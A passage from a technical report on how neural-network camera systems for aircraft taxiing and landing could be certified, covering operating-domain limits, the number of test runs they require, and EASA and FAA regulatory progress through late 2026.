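For the taxiing system, part of a domain description could look like this. The limits are illustrative, and brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Parameter | Inside the domain | How to check it in service |
|---|---|---|
| Sun angle | 5° to 70° above the horizon, in any direction relative to the camera | Clock, position and heading |
| Runway markings | One centreline in view, at least 0.2 brighter than the runway, and no crossing runway | Survey of each runway |
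| Tyre marks | Rubber never hides two neighbouring centreline dashes | Inspections, repeated as rubber builds up |

Dividing the sun's height into 5° steps and its direction into 15° steps gives 13 × 24 = 312 boxes. The developer can remove any that are impossible at a given airport. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one box is below 1%, a tester again needs 299 random runs without a failure. But if the true rate were 1% in every box, about 16 of the 312 would pass this test by chance. Keeping the risk of any such mistake below 5% takes 870 runs per box, or about 271,000 in total, which is 94 days of simulated taxiing.

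The 4,000 runs by Fremont and colleagues would supply only about 13 per box even if spread evenly, and 13 successes rule out only failure rates above 21%. The simulated runs would also need support from real images, at least for low sun and for the angles at which the aircraft's shadow enters the view. A proof over a range of sun heights could replace some runs, but so far such a proof exists only for a braking car in a simulator.

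Coverage of markings is easier to define because an operator uses a limited number of runways. The developer could survey each runway, collect real images of it, and test the network with paint contrast decreasing to the limit of 0.2. A geometric proof could add assurance for aircraft positions between those in the test images.

Excluding crossings on the TaxiNet runway by leaving out the stretch from 1,200 to 1,600 m would remove a fifth of the 2,000 m that Fremont and colleagues tested. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second takes 80 seconds to pass through that stretch, and a pilot or another system would have to steer during that time.

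The tyre-mark entry describes what rubber does to the paint, because the marks themselves can take endless shapes. If dashes start every 60 m, a 2,000 m runway has about 33 of them. The rule that no two neighbouring dashes can be hidden still allows more than 9.2 million patterns of hidden and visible dashes across the runway. But a 30-second run covers 150 m, so it passes only two or three dashes, and any three in a row have only five possible patterns: all visible, any one hidden, or the first and last hidden.

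Testing those five patterns in every sun box gives 1,560 combinations. Each needs 1,030 runs by the same standard as before, for a total of about 1.6 million. That is 558 days of simulated taxiing, which 100 simulators could finish in less than six days. The simulated rubber would also have to match real images of touchdown zones taken before and after cleaning.

The existing taxiing evidence covers very little of this entry, since it is limited to one network and one kind of simulated mark. The entry also omits streaks on bare runway, which could resemble a painted line without hiding any dash. Describing such streaks would require another parameter, probably one of those that developers can define only in words.

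EASA expects the system to monitor whether it is inside its domain. An aircraft can calculate the sun's position without the camera, but it can check runway paint and rubber deposits only from the same images the network uses or from a survey that may be out of date. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect changes in the data after deployment. To answer well for a runway camera, an applicant would have to state who measures the rubber and how often.

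### The rules in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

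These first proposed rules cover only systems that assist or cooperate with a person. An aircraft that taxied or landed without human supervision would count as advanced automation. EASA (2026) addressed that category in a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August.

The limits on assurance level matter more for landing. EASA will initially accept machine learning only in parts below levels A and B. An undetected position error just before touchdown could be catastrophic, which would normally call for level A. Developers of ordinary systems can sometimes assign a lower level to one part if an independent part protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this within the machine-learning component, which consists of the trained models and their data processing. A separate monitor, like those in Cofer's taxiing design, might still reduce the system's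 reliance on the network.

Industry is writing its own standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, through a joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analysed why existing standards cannot be used reliably for AI. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

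The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide, starting with functions that can do little harm, and that its 2024 roadmap sets no detailed certification rules. The FAA was also concerned that the draft standard covered too much about how developers build a network and too little about the finished product.

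As of 2025, the FAA expected applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished model: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Proofs about brightness and noise give evidence about sensitivity, and measured error bounds do the same for expected error and confidence. Completeness depends on the same list of operating conditions that EASA requires, so a developer would need something like the worked entry for either regulator.

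### Certified systems

None of these documents describes a certified system that relies on a neural network to detect the runway. EASA uses Daedalean's landing system and a Boeing taxiing system as trial cases for its guidance. Daedalean's system, whose only external sensor is a camera, would guide the pilot of a small aircraft towards a hard-surface runway by day and in good visibility, when the pilot can also see the runway.

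Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has agreed on a way to certify one neural network, which is part of a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose this function because its errors would have little effect on safety (level D). The network uses no runway images, so the case sets a precedent for the approval process but not for evidence about light or markings.

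Regulators can certify automatic landing. In September 2026, the aircraft maker Pilatus announced that the FAA and EASA had approved an emergency system for its PC-12 PRO that lands the aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, reports that the system uses weather, aircraft status and navigation data to choose an airport and calculate a route. Ryan doesn't mention a camera or neural network, but also doesn't say which sensors guide the touchdown.
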